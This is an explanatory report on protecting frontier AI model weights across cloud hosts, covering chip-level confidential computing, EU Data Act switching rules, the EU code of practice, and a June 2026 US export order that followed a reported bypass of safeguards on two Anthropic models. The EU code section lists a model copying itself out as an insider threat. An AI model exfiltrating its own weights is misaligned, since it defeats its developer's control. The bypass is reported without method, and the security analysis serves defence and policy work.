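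In October, Anthropic added two goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. One covers the physical security of data centres, and the other covers the security of the software platform underneath its models. Anthropic said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal machines, which a customer rents without the provider's usual software on them. With bare metal, less of the provider's code has access to the weights, but the customer has more to secure. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. The public roadmap omits some details, including ones that might help attackers.

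Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Since then it has used prototypes mainly to measure how much isolation slows the work, and it has put off the matching physical security. In a poorly guarded building, the host's staff could still physically reach the machines on an isolated network.

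### Which chips can keep a host out

Confidential computing would settle much of the argument about cloud staff, because a technician who can't read a chip's memory can't copy the weights from it. In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use the technique throughout the development of its models, according to its *Previous goals*. By April it had chosen two other projects. The choice of chips is one obstacle, because in early 2026 only Nvidia's AI accelerators offered confidential computing as a standard feature for customers.

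Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation and kept it in the next, Blackwell. In January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and the links between them. This wider protection matters for frontier models because they are too large for one chip and have to pass data among many.

Google offers confidential computing on some machines with Nvidia GPUs. For TPUs, it announced a narrower service in November 2025, Private AI Compute, which runs Google's own Gemini models in a sealed environment so that Google's staff cannot see users' data. Protecting another developer's weights on rented TPUs is a different task, because Google would have to prove to a competitor that Google itself could not access the weights.

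Amazon uses a system called Nitro, which combines special hardware with a small amount of software. Amazon says Nitro gives its staff no way to read the memory of a customer's machine. In 2024 the company announced plans to encrypt the data passing between Nitro and its Trainium2 chips. These measures restrict administrators who work through software, but they do less against someone who opens the machine, unless the accelerator also protects its own memory.

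AMD encrypts memory on its server processors, but this protection does not extend to its separate Instinct accelerators.

Anthropic depends heavily on TPUs and Trainium, so with the hardware of early 2026 it could not have put every copy of Claude behind the same barrier. Using only Nvidia's chips would have made that easier. Anthropic could still have changed hosts, because many cloud companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, but it would have given up a lot of capacity and depended on one chipmaker.

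### The weakest host

No one has published the real chance that a given host will lose a model's weights, so the following figures are illustrative. They assume at first that the hosts are independent. If host *i* has a yearly chance pᵢ of losing the weights, the yearly chance that at least one of *n* hosts loses them is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

| Hosts and their yearly risks | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
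|---|---|
| One host at 2% | 2% |
| Three hosts at 2% | 5.9% |
| Ten hosts at 2% | 18.3% |
| Three hosts at 1%, 1% and 10% | 11.8% |
| The same three, with the first two made perfect | 10% |
| The same three, with the last improved to 1% | 3.0% |

Three uneven hosts can be worse than three average ones, and most of the risk comes from the weakest. Eliminating all risk at the two good hosts would lower the total by less than two percentage points. Bringing the weakest host up to their standard would remove about three-quarters of the total risk. The total is also higher than the risk at the weakest host alone, so Habryka's "at most as good" if anything understates the risk for a developer with several hosts.

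The calculation gives no reason to think Volta or Lambda is the weak one. A new company with one large customer may build to that customer's specification, but it has no long record for a customer to inspect. An established cloud company has more staff and older systems.

The least realistic assumption is that the hosts' risks are independent, since every host depends on Anthropic's engineers and software. Suppose that half of each host's 2 per cent risk comes from this shared cause. One host still has a risk of about 2 per cent, but ten hosts have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 10.5 per cent, instead of 18.3 per cent. If all the risk were shared, ten hosts would have the same 2 per cent risk as one.

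This makes extra hosts look safer than they may be, because the shared risk does not stay fixed as hosts are added. A developer that adds a host usually needs more engineers with access and more code for moving and running the model, especially if the hosts use different chips. An intruder who breaks into a careless host may also reach the developer's central systems. Each of these raises the shared risk for every host, including the most secure.

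### Leaving a weak host

The figures so far cover a single year, but the benefit of being able to leave a host appears over several. Suppose a developer depends on one host with a yearly risk of 10 per cent. Over three years, the chance of a loss is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If the developer moves after the first year to a host with a 1 per cent yearly risk, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. A developer that uses the three uneven hosts has about a 31 per cent chance of a loss if it keeps all of them for three years, and about a 15 per cent chance if it drops the weak one after the first year.

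On these assumptions, a developer that uses three hosts and drops the bad one faces much less risk than a developer stuck with a bad host. It still faces far more risk than a developer with one well-chosen host, which has a risk of about 3 per cent over three years. Portability therefore helps security most when a developer cannot tell in advance which hosts are careless but can find out later.

Poor weight security is difficult to detect. An outage is visible at once, but a host that guards weights badly may work perfectly for years. The developer needs inspections, trustworthy logs and reports of near misses, and its contract with the host has to provide for them. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has not published the security terms of those contracts.

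Long commitments make it harder for a developer to act on inspection findings. The Nscale and Volta agreements run for six years and the Trainium commitment for ten. A developer could remove its weights from a careless host, but it would keep paying for idle machines and, during a shortage, could not quickly replace the lost capacity. Its threat to leave would be more credible if the contract let it stop paying after a serious security failure.

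## European law: the right to switch clouds and the duty to protect weights

A developer can leave a careless host more easily if the law limits how long the host can make it stay and what the host can charge for the move. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), a regulation on access to data, sets such limits for cloud services, and they have applied since September 2025. Other European rules require the developers of the most capable models to protect their weights from theft. Whether these rules conflict with the Data Act, which requires a company to let digital property go, depends on who owns the weights.

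### The case for a right to switch

The Data Act's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, give competition as the main reason for its rules on switching. If customers can leave their cloud provider, new providers can compete for them. Customers that can use several providers also depend less on each one, and EU law already treats such dependence as a resilience issue for banks. The EU had earlier encouraged providers to write voluntary codes of conduct on switching, but few adopted them. High fees for moving data out, known as egress charges, discouraged customers from leaving.

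The recitals assert these benefits without estimating their size, and they don't discuss the theft of AI models. They call for security to be preserved during a move. The old provider must extend the level of security it promised for the service to the connections and devices it uses for the transfer.

### What a cloud company has to do

Article 23 forbids providers from imposing commercial, technical, contractual or organisational obstacles on customers who want to switch to another provider, move to their own data centre, or use several providers at once. The rules cover rented infrastructure, platforms for building software, and finished software delivered over a network. They apply to any provider with customers in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

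Under Article 25, every contract must include a timetable for leaving:

1. The customer gives notice, which the contract may set at no more than two months.
2. A transition of at most 30 days follows. The old provider keeps the service running, helps with the move and maintains a high level of security, especially for data in transit.
3. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
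4. The old provider then erases the customer's data and digital assets, provided that the switch has succeeded.

If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the provider must tell the customer within 14 working days, justify the delay and name an alternative period of up to seven months. The burden of proof is on the provider. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.

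A host could therefore still have a departing developer's files about four months after receiving notice, or about ten months if the transition is long. A developer worried about theft can delete its own files as soon as the new site works, but backups made by the host are harder for it to delete. The contract must guarantee that the host will erase them, but the Act provides no procedure for checking that it has.

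Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching only what it costs them, and after that they may charge nothing. Ending these charges matters less for weights than for ordinary business records. At an illustrative price of ten cents a gigabyte, a developer would pay about $100 to move a terabyte of weights, while a hospital would pay about $100,000 to move a petabyte of scans. Providers may still charge at cost for traffic between clouds that a customer uses in parallel, as a developer with several hosts does.

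The larger expense for a developer is ending its contract early. The ban on switching charges does not cover early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, and one recital accepts such penalties if they are proportionate. A developer with a six-year agreement could therefore have a legal right to leave and still owe a large sum. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how large a penalty must be to count as a contractual obstacle forbidden by Article 23.

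The duty to give technical help depends on the type of service. A company that rents out infrastructure must take all reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" at the new provider, meaning comparable results from the same input for the features both services share. It does not have to rebuild its service on a competitor's machines. A developer moving from Google's TPUs to Nvidia GPUs elsewhere could expect documentation and support from Google but would have to adapt its own software to the new chips.

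Providers of platforms and finished software must offer open interfaces free of charge, with enough information for others to write software that connects to them. They have no duty to help with functional equivalence. Once the EU publishes common standards for a type of service, providers of that type of service have 12 months to comply. Until then, they must export the customer's data in a structured, commonly used format on request.

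Article 31 exempts test versions from all the switching rules. It also lifts the duty on functional equivalence and the ban on switching charges for services that a provider has mostly custom-built for one customer and does not sell broadly from its catalogue. A campus built for a single AI developer may well qualify, so the biggest computing deals may therefore carry the weakest legal right to switch. Such a campus may even fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, and the campus would have one tenant for six years.

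### Exportable data, digital assets and trade secrets

The Act does not mention model weights, so their treatment depends on two definitions. "Exportable data" are the inputs and outputs, with their metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. "Digital assets" are items such as applications, settings and virtual machines that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider it is leaving.

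Weights could fit either definition. A file of weights produced by a training run is an output. If the customer owns the weights, or has a licence from someone other than the cloud company, it also has an independent right to use them.

The exclusions matter most when the weights belong to someone other than the customer. Exportable data exclude anything that is the provider's or a third party's intellectual property or trade secret. Under Article 30(6), providers also need not transfer such digital assets or compromise the security of the service.

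Article 25(2)(f) also exempts data specific to the internal functioning of the provider's service if exporting it could expose the provider's trade secrets. The contract must list the exempt categories of data exhaustively, and the exemption must not "impede or delay" the switch. A customer's lawyer could use that condition to argue that the provider must release the weights, because the customer cannot continue its work elsewhere without them and withholding them therefore impedes the switch. Recital 82 helps this argument because it attaches the same condition to the exclusion of trade secrets generally.

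The provider's lawyer has the stronger reply. The definition of exportable data excludes trade secrets without any condition, and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. Article 25(2)(f) can still cover data that are not secret in themselves but would reveal a secret, such as detailed logs of how a provider divides work among its machines. This answers the objection, which the customer's lawyer might raise, that the clause is redundant if the definition already excludes every secret. On this reading, the condition in the clause limits what a provider may withhold from its logs and does not give customers a claim to a developer's weights.

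### What three customers can take

Suppose first that a French developer trains a model on GPUs rented from a cloud company and stores the model there. The weights are the developer's property and the output of its work, so it can take them under either definition. It can also take its training data, code and settings. The cloud company keeps its management software and any tools it has licensed to the developer only for use on the company's machines.

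An American developer might not have the right to switch. The Act protects customers in the Union, so a contract between two American companies for machines in Texas falls outside it. If a developer's American parent rents machines in Frankfurt for its European subsidiary, lawyers could argue about which of the two is the customer. A developer that controls its files can usually copy them out without relying on the Act. The right is most useful when the host is uncooperative or the contract is unfavourable.

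The second customer is a firm that has fine-tuned an open-weight model. If it did the work on rented machines, it can take the fine-tuned model to another host. The underlying weights belong to the model's developer, so they may not count as exportable data. But the firm's licence from that developer would normally remain valid at another host, so the fine-tuned model is one of the firm's digital assets.

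The answer is less certain if the cloud company fine-tuned the model as a managed service and never gave the firm the file. The firm supplied the examples and paid for the training, so it can argue that its use of the service helped to generate the new weights. The provider can argue that the weights reflect its secret training methods. The provider's argument seems weak if the service used standard methods on a public model, and stronger if the provider contributed its own data or techniques. The provider could also withhold a version compressed for its own chips and export an ordinary one, because withholding the compressed version would not delay the move.

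Releasing these weights adds little to the risk of proliferation, because anyone can already download the original model. The main security risk is to the firm, because the fine-tuned model may have memorised parts of its confidential data.

The third customer sends requests to a closed model through an interface. When it switches providers, it can take its prompts, the model's answers, the documents it uploaded and the examples it prepared for fine-tuning, but not the model itself. The weights existed before the firm became a customer, they are the developer's trade secret, and the firm's right to use the model ends with its contract. If the firm buys access through a cloud company, the developer is a third party, and the definition of exportable data also excludes third parties' property.

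A firm that fine-tunes a closed model presents a harder case. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the results of the firm's training in a small additional file, called an adapter. The firm might claim the adapter as something its use helped generate. The developer could answer that the adapter's structure reveals details of the secret model. Even if the firm won, the adapter would work only with weights it does not have. Its training examples are more useful because it can use them to fine-tune a different model.

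The right to move to one's own data centre does not change this, because the customer may take its data there but the provider does not have to develop an on-premises version of its product. A customer of a closed model also has no right to an equivalent model elsewhere, so the Act does not meet the European demand for models that no foreign government can withdraw.

### The duty to protect weights

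The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market, to provide adequate cybersecurity. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations for training might soon cover hundreds of models.

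Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and what the code calls non-state external threats. Such a threat is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. This closely matches the attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop. The stated minimum excludes states, but a signatory must also include any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and probable future capabilities.

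The code requires more protection against insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard appears to require. Its examples of insiders include senior managers, senior researchers and spies who have infiltrated the company, as well as a model that copies itself out. A signatory would struggle to justify a security goal that leaves out threats from employees with access to the weights, as ASL-3 does, though the code does not specify how well defences against insiders must work.

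The code also bears on Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement over whether a cloud company's staff are insiders. It defines insider threats by access to an organisation's sensitive resources, not by who employs the attacker. A cloud company's technician who can access the weights seems to fit that definition. This supports Karnofsky's broad use of the word, but with the opposite consequence, because signatories must defend against insiders rather than put them out of scope.

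Appendix 4 of the code lists security measures, including six for "unreleased" weights. The word makes more sense as "unpublished" than as "not yet on sale", because the duty to protect weights lasts until a developer publishes or securely deletes them. On that reading, the six measures also cover the weights of closed models already on the market.

| Aim | Measure in the code | What a second host adds |
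|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that store weights | The developer needs reliable information about the host's machines and backups |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls and alerts | The controls have to cover the host's administrators |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate, and keys on a dedicated security chip | Someone has to control the keys at each site |
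| Limit decrypted copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents | Another site has readable weights in memory |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing in attested TEEs, "as appropriate" | The protection available depends on the host's chips |
| Prevent physical access | Entry for required staff only, with regular inspections | The developer has to inspect the building or rely on the host |

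A signatory must account for every location but may have as many as it likes, whereas RAND's SL3 allows only a small number. The words "as appropriate" give developers some freedom over TEEs, as does a general rule letting them replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. A developer whose model runs on accelerators without confidential computing can still comply if its other defences meet the security goal. It must explain the substitution in a report to the EU's AI Office and say how far its security follows guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office may see the full report, but the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a particular host is secure enough.

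A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable model is available to download. Companies therefore don't have to spend money protecting a model that is no better than a free one. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, the duty to protect a closed model may end within about a year of its release. Its developer would still have commercial reasons to protect it.

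The Data Act adds some protection against governments that use legal orders rather than hacking. Under Article 32, cloud companies must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with EU law or the law of a member state. Weights are probably non-personal data, although a model can memorise personal details from its training text. Cloud companies must also publish which country has jurisdiction over their infrastructure and describe their protective measures in general terms. These disclosures help a developer compare hosts before sending weights to one, but they don't protect against covert operations.

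### One company under both sets of rules

Suppose the French developer has signed the code, sells access to its model through an interface, and wants to leave its cloud host. Under the Data Act, it can demand the host's help with the move because it is a customer, but it must also let its own customers leave because it is a provider.

Before sending the weights, the developer checks that the new host can stop the attackers named in the developer's security goal. The developer records the new location in its register and transfers the weights in encrypted form. The old host must maintain security for its part of the transfer, but it is not responsible for security at the new site. While both hosts have copies, the developer must protect both copies. If the security checks at the new site take longer than 30 days, the developer can extend the transition.

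Once the new site works, the developer deletes the files at the old one. If the developer alone controls the encryption key and destroys it, any encrypted backup the old host has kept becomes unreadable. Destroying the key doesn't protect the weights if someone at the host copied them from memory while the model was running.

Meanwhile, one of the developer's customers switches to a competing model. The developer exports the customer's prompts, answers and other data, but not the model's weights. It can comply with both the Data Act and its duty to protect the weights because the Act lets it move them to a new host but never requires it to give them to anyone it has not chosen.

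A host might still use security as an excuse, saying that exporting certain settings would weaken its defences when its real aim is to keep the customer. A developer might refuse to export useful records of how a customer's AI agents behaved, saying they reveal how its safeguards work. The European Union allowed providers to withhold data whose export would expose them to cyberattack, but recital 82 says such exemptions should not delay switching. A court or regulator would have to examine the particular records to decide whether security or switching should take priority.

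The right to switch clouds and the duty to protect weights would conflict if the law were different. If the EU required providers of closed models to ensure functional equivalence on a customer's own machines, a developer might have to send its weights to those machines. The same could happen if fine-tuned weights counted as exportable data even when they contained a trade secret. The developer would then have to meet its security goal at a site it had not chosen, and under the code, another law's requirement to make the copy would not excuse weak security.

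### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Data Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists standard contract clauses for cloud computing and exemptions for small businesses from some switching rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes more flexible rules for custom-made services other than rented infrastructure.

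Switching has been one of the contested parts of the package. Another law firm's briefing, Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), names the switching rules and trade secret protection as businesses' two main concerns. Among the national comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), Finland asked for a Danish proposal to simplify the whole switching chapter to be considered. The Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, then produced several compromise texts between April and June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* lists cloud switching among the commercially sensitive areas the Council's text affects. The disputed points include early termination penalties and relief for smaller providers with contracts from before 12 September 2025.

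These changes would mainly reduce what providers owe to departing customers. They would not give customers a claim to a provider's weights, so they would create no new conflict with the code. But they could make it harder for a developer to leave a smaller host or get out of an old contract.

The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October, but final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that two of the Parliament's committees published a joint draft in June with additional provisions on overseeing the Data Act. The Parliament has since paused its talks because of divisions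 within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December update from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation campaigning for further simplification. The ban on switching charges will therefore probably take effect in January 2027, before the EU adopts any amendment.

In 2025, the Commission announced plans for a separate bill, the Cloud and AI Development Act, with the aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026) described the mixed response to the bill in June. EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to pass. More data centres would give developers a wider choice of hosts in Europe, but a developer that has signed the code could use only those that met its security goal.

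## Export controls on models: the June 2026 directive

European law helps a developer move its weights to another host, but the developer's own government may restrict where it can send them. The United States planned such restrictions in January 2025. In June 2026 it went further and barred foreigners from using two models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Bureau chose training computation as a reasonable proxy for capability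 and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

The Bureau's reasoning resembled the argument for limiting the number of hosts. Anyone who steals weights can immediately send copies anywhere, and storing weights abroad adds some risk, even in an allied country. But the Bureau also thought American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It therefore planned to allow weights to be exported under conditions that depended mainly on who would hold them.

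Companies based in the United States or in 18 listed allies could receive weights without an individual licence. They could also store the weights in most other countries if the site met security conditions, but not in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for companies based elsewhere. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list. For example, an American cloud company could have installed a frontier model in Warsaw, while a Polish company there would have needed a licence it was unlikely to get.

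For weights stored outside the listed countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security required:

- machines that no other organisation used;
- a limit on how fast data could leave through each interface, set by what the interface legitimately needed;
- a narrow, well-reviewed interface wherever the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months;
- a yearly outside audit against the standard for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data;
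- server rooms without windows, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
- vetting that excluded anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

The first condition matches RAND's SL3. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month test would apply to any interface that could send out more than about 63 kilobytes a second. Interfaces above that rate needed extra protection but were not banned. RAND's example for SL4 is a hard limit at one-fortieth of that rate.

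The Bureau exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained above the threshold, and it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. The controls would therefore have applied only to the most capable closed models, and the cutoff would have risen as open-weight models improved.

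The Bureau also added no restriction on using a model through an app or API. It wanted to keep the weights in secure places and make the benefits available almost everywhere, and it thought this kind of access could do both. A customer in Brazil could have used a model even though no Brazilian company could obtain its weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the Bureau stopped enforcement while it worked on the rescission and a replacement. The formal rescission was slow, and a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the conditions on storing weights.

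### Nineteen days without Fable

The government kept its general powers over exports, and on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them in a letter to Anthropic about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the researchers worked for Amazon, one of the companies that host Claude.

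The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, but this one was far broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it provided the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Diffusion Rule would not have required a licence for those employees, because it exempted the staff of American and allied companies.

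The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could not tell a Canadian in Toronto from an American there, or a French engineer in California from her American colleagues, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who bought the models through a cloud company also lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

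Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the more widely used model. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

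Anthropic added safeguards against the reported bypass. It also agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which covers exports, transfers within a foreign country and releases to foreigners in the United States. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft regained it soon afterwards.

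### A control on use

The Commerce Department treated a foreign customer's access to a model as an export, even if the model ran in a data centre in Virginia and the customer received only a few paragraphs of text. Anthropic could therefore breach the order without any weights crossing a border.

The Bureau had previously taken a different position. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

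Mayer Brown identifies further weaknesses in the legal case. The department cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. That rule covers named countries, including China and Russia, and the department had never before used either ground to restrict all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Since the department has lifted the requirement, a court may never settle the question.

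The department may have intended the order more narrowly, to control only the models' ability to produce cyberattacks without claiming power over AI models in general. But it published neither the order nor its criteria. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this left the industry and the public uncertain about the threat and about which companies might be next.

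The order also appears to have covered weights, since it required a licence for any export of the models, any re-export between foreign countries and any transfer within one. A local copy might therefore not have prevented the outage. If a French company had held the weights of Fable 5 in Paris, it could physically have kept the model running. But on the department's reasoning, each new foreign user might have needed a licence, and the company would have risked American penalties. An American cloud company in Paris would have had little choice but to comply.

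### What China could restrict

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, point out that China has its own controls and could restrict future generations of its companies' models. Countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind, for example after someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. These countries could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get newer ones.

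A government can restrict where companies keep a model, who may use it, or both. The two American measures took different approaches.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most capable closed models | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| Moving a model to foreign machines | Licence, with exceptions for hosts from listed countries | Licence |
| Foreign use through an interface | No new limits | Licence |
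| Outcome | Never enforced | Lifted after 18 days |

If China adopted a rule like the first, a foreign bank could keep using a restricted Chinese model but would need Beijing's approval to have it moved to a data centre in the bank's own country. Under an order like the second, the bank could lose access to the model altogether.

Even if export law leaves out interfaces, a Chinese developer could still withdraw a service, or its government could find another way to make it do so.

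### Guarantees and local fallbacks

Five days after the June order, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on what other countries want from AI. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (Stanford FSI), describes the main foreign reaction to the Fable case as alarm that Washington had a "kill switch", rather than concern about what the model could do. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

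The most detailed answer comes from Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue that most countries cannot train their own frontier models, since a single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. What such countries can afford is the ability to run models trained by others, which they call sovereignty at the level of inference. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their proposal has several layers:

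1. Governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any cut-off, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and remedies if the guarantee fails.
2. Organisations with critical systems use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and get notice and transition terms in their contracts where they can.
3. They keep an open-weight model as a fallback, with the weights stored locally and enough machines to run it, and they regularly practise switching to it.
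4. Small countries share computing centres, and all countries train people who can test and operate models.
5. None of this replaces ordinary cyber security, which still stops most attacks.

The third layer requires local weights rather than a hosted open-weight service because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as an API. Running the weights locally also requires suitable hardware. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends using 64 or more accelerators.

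Little in this proposal requires a developer to send closed weights abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski mention licensed models as an option for local machines, but their fallback uses weights that are already public, so it doesn't add to the risk of theft. They accept that it may be less capable than the best closed models. A ministry could probably use it to sort security alerts and review code during an outage, but might be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model.

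The guarantee is therefore the most important layer for anyone who needs frontier models, and also the most doubtful. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If allies did not trust an assurance about GPS, they have little reason to trust one about a private company's model. Unlike Galileo, a frontier model loses its value within a year or so, and few countries could pay to keep replacing it.

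Stanford FSI lists other obstacles. The United States could offer access in return for commitments on safety and security, but many governments do not see it as a reliable long-term partner. A country with something to withhold, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, may get better terms than one without. That leverage may work only once, because American companies would then look for other suppliers. Many governments also worry more about lost jobs and dependence than about the catastrophic risks that a safety bargain would address.

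### What the sovereignty products provide

Companies already sell products meant to reduce this dependence. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main ones from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They found real gains in control over data and machines, but concluded that the products often change the form of dependence on these companies instead of removing it.

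They sort the cloud products into three tiers. In the first, the American company runs everything and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so it cannot read their stored data. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. These measures protect the customer's data, but they would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the order went to Anthropic and took effect before any court could hear a challenge.

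In the second tier, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. France has two such companies, S3NS and Bleu. The defence group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while Bleu uses Microsoft's. The arrangement is meant to put customers' data beyond the reach of American legal demands. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has EU-resident staff, but Amazon owns it, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower. If a customer of any of these clouds calls a closed American model through the developer's API, a French or German operator cannot keep that model running.

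The third tier is disconnected clouds, which run in the customer's own building or another secure site with no link to the provider's global network. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. A model already installed there could keep running after a remote cut-off, at least until the system needed an update or a spare part. This is the only tier designed to withstand a kill switch, and it also puts weights furthest from the developer's control. Meinhardt and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily tell how disconnected some of these systems are.

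Under OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026, OpenAI offers governments versions of its products adapted to local needs. About half of the initiatives involve Stargate, its data-centre programme, and some would run OpenAI's models on machines inside the partner country. The partner can use the model but cannot inspect or change it. Local machines keep data in the country and may provide faster service, but OpenAI can still withdraw the model, and the US government can order it to do so. OpenAI can also change its plans for commercial reasons, as it did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

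Nvidia comes closest to selling ownership. It supplies complete data centres and open-weight models that the buyer can alter, often to national telephone companies. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries. No one can switch off these models from abroad, but the buyer still depends on Nvidia for chips and on American export policy for permission to receive them.

A customer can avoid a remote shutoff by accepting an open-weight model or by holding closed weights on disconnected machines. The other products mostly protect data, which customers did not lose in June.

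### For and against the switch

The Fable case is good evidence for keeping the ability to shut a model off. After researchers found a way around the safeguards of a model in use around the world, Anthropic stopped all use of it, added protection and restored the service in less than three weeks. If foreign governments or customers had held working copies, Anthropic could not have been sure that they would stop using them or install the new safeguards. The June order worked at once because Anthropic still controlled access to the weights, whereas American controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s because people could copy and share it freely.

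It is less clear how much danger the order averted. Anthropic considered the reported weaknesses minor and said other models had them too. If so, an attacker could have used another model, and the outage achieved little. The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. But the ability to switch off a model can be worth having even if its first use was a mistake, since the next flaw may be more serious.

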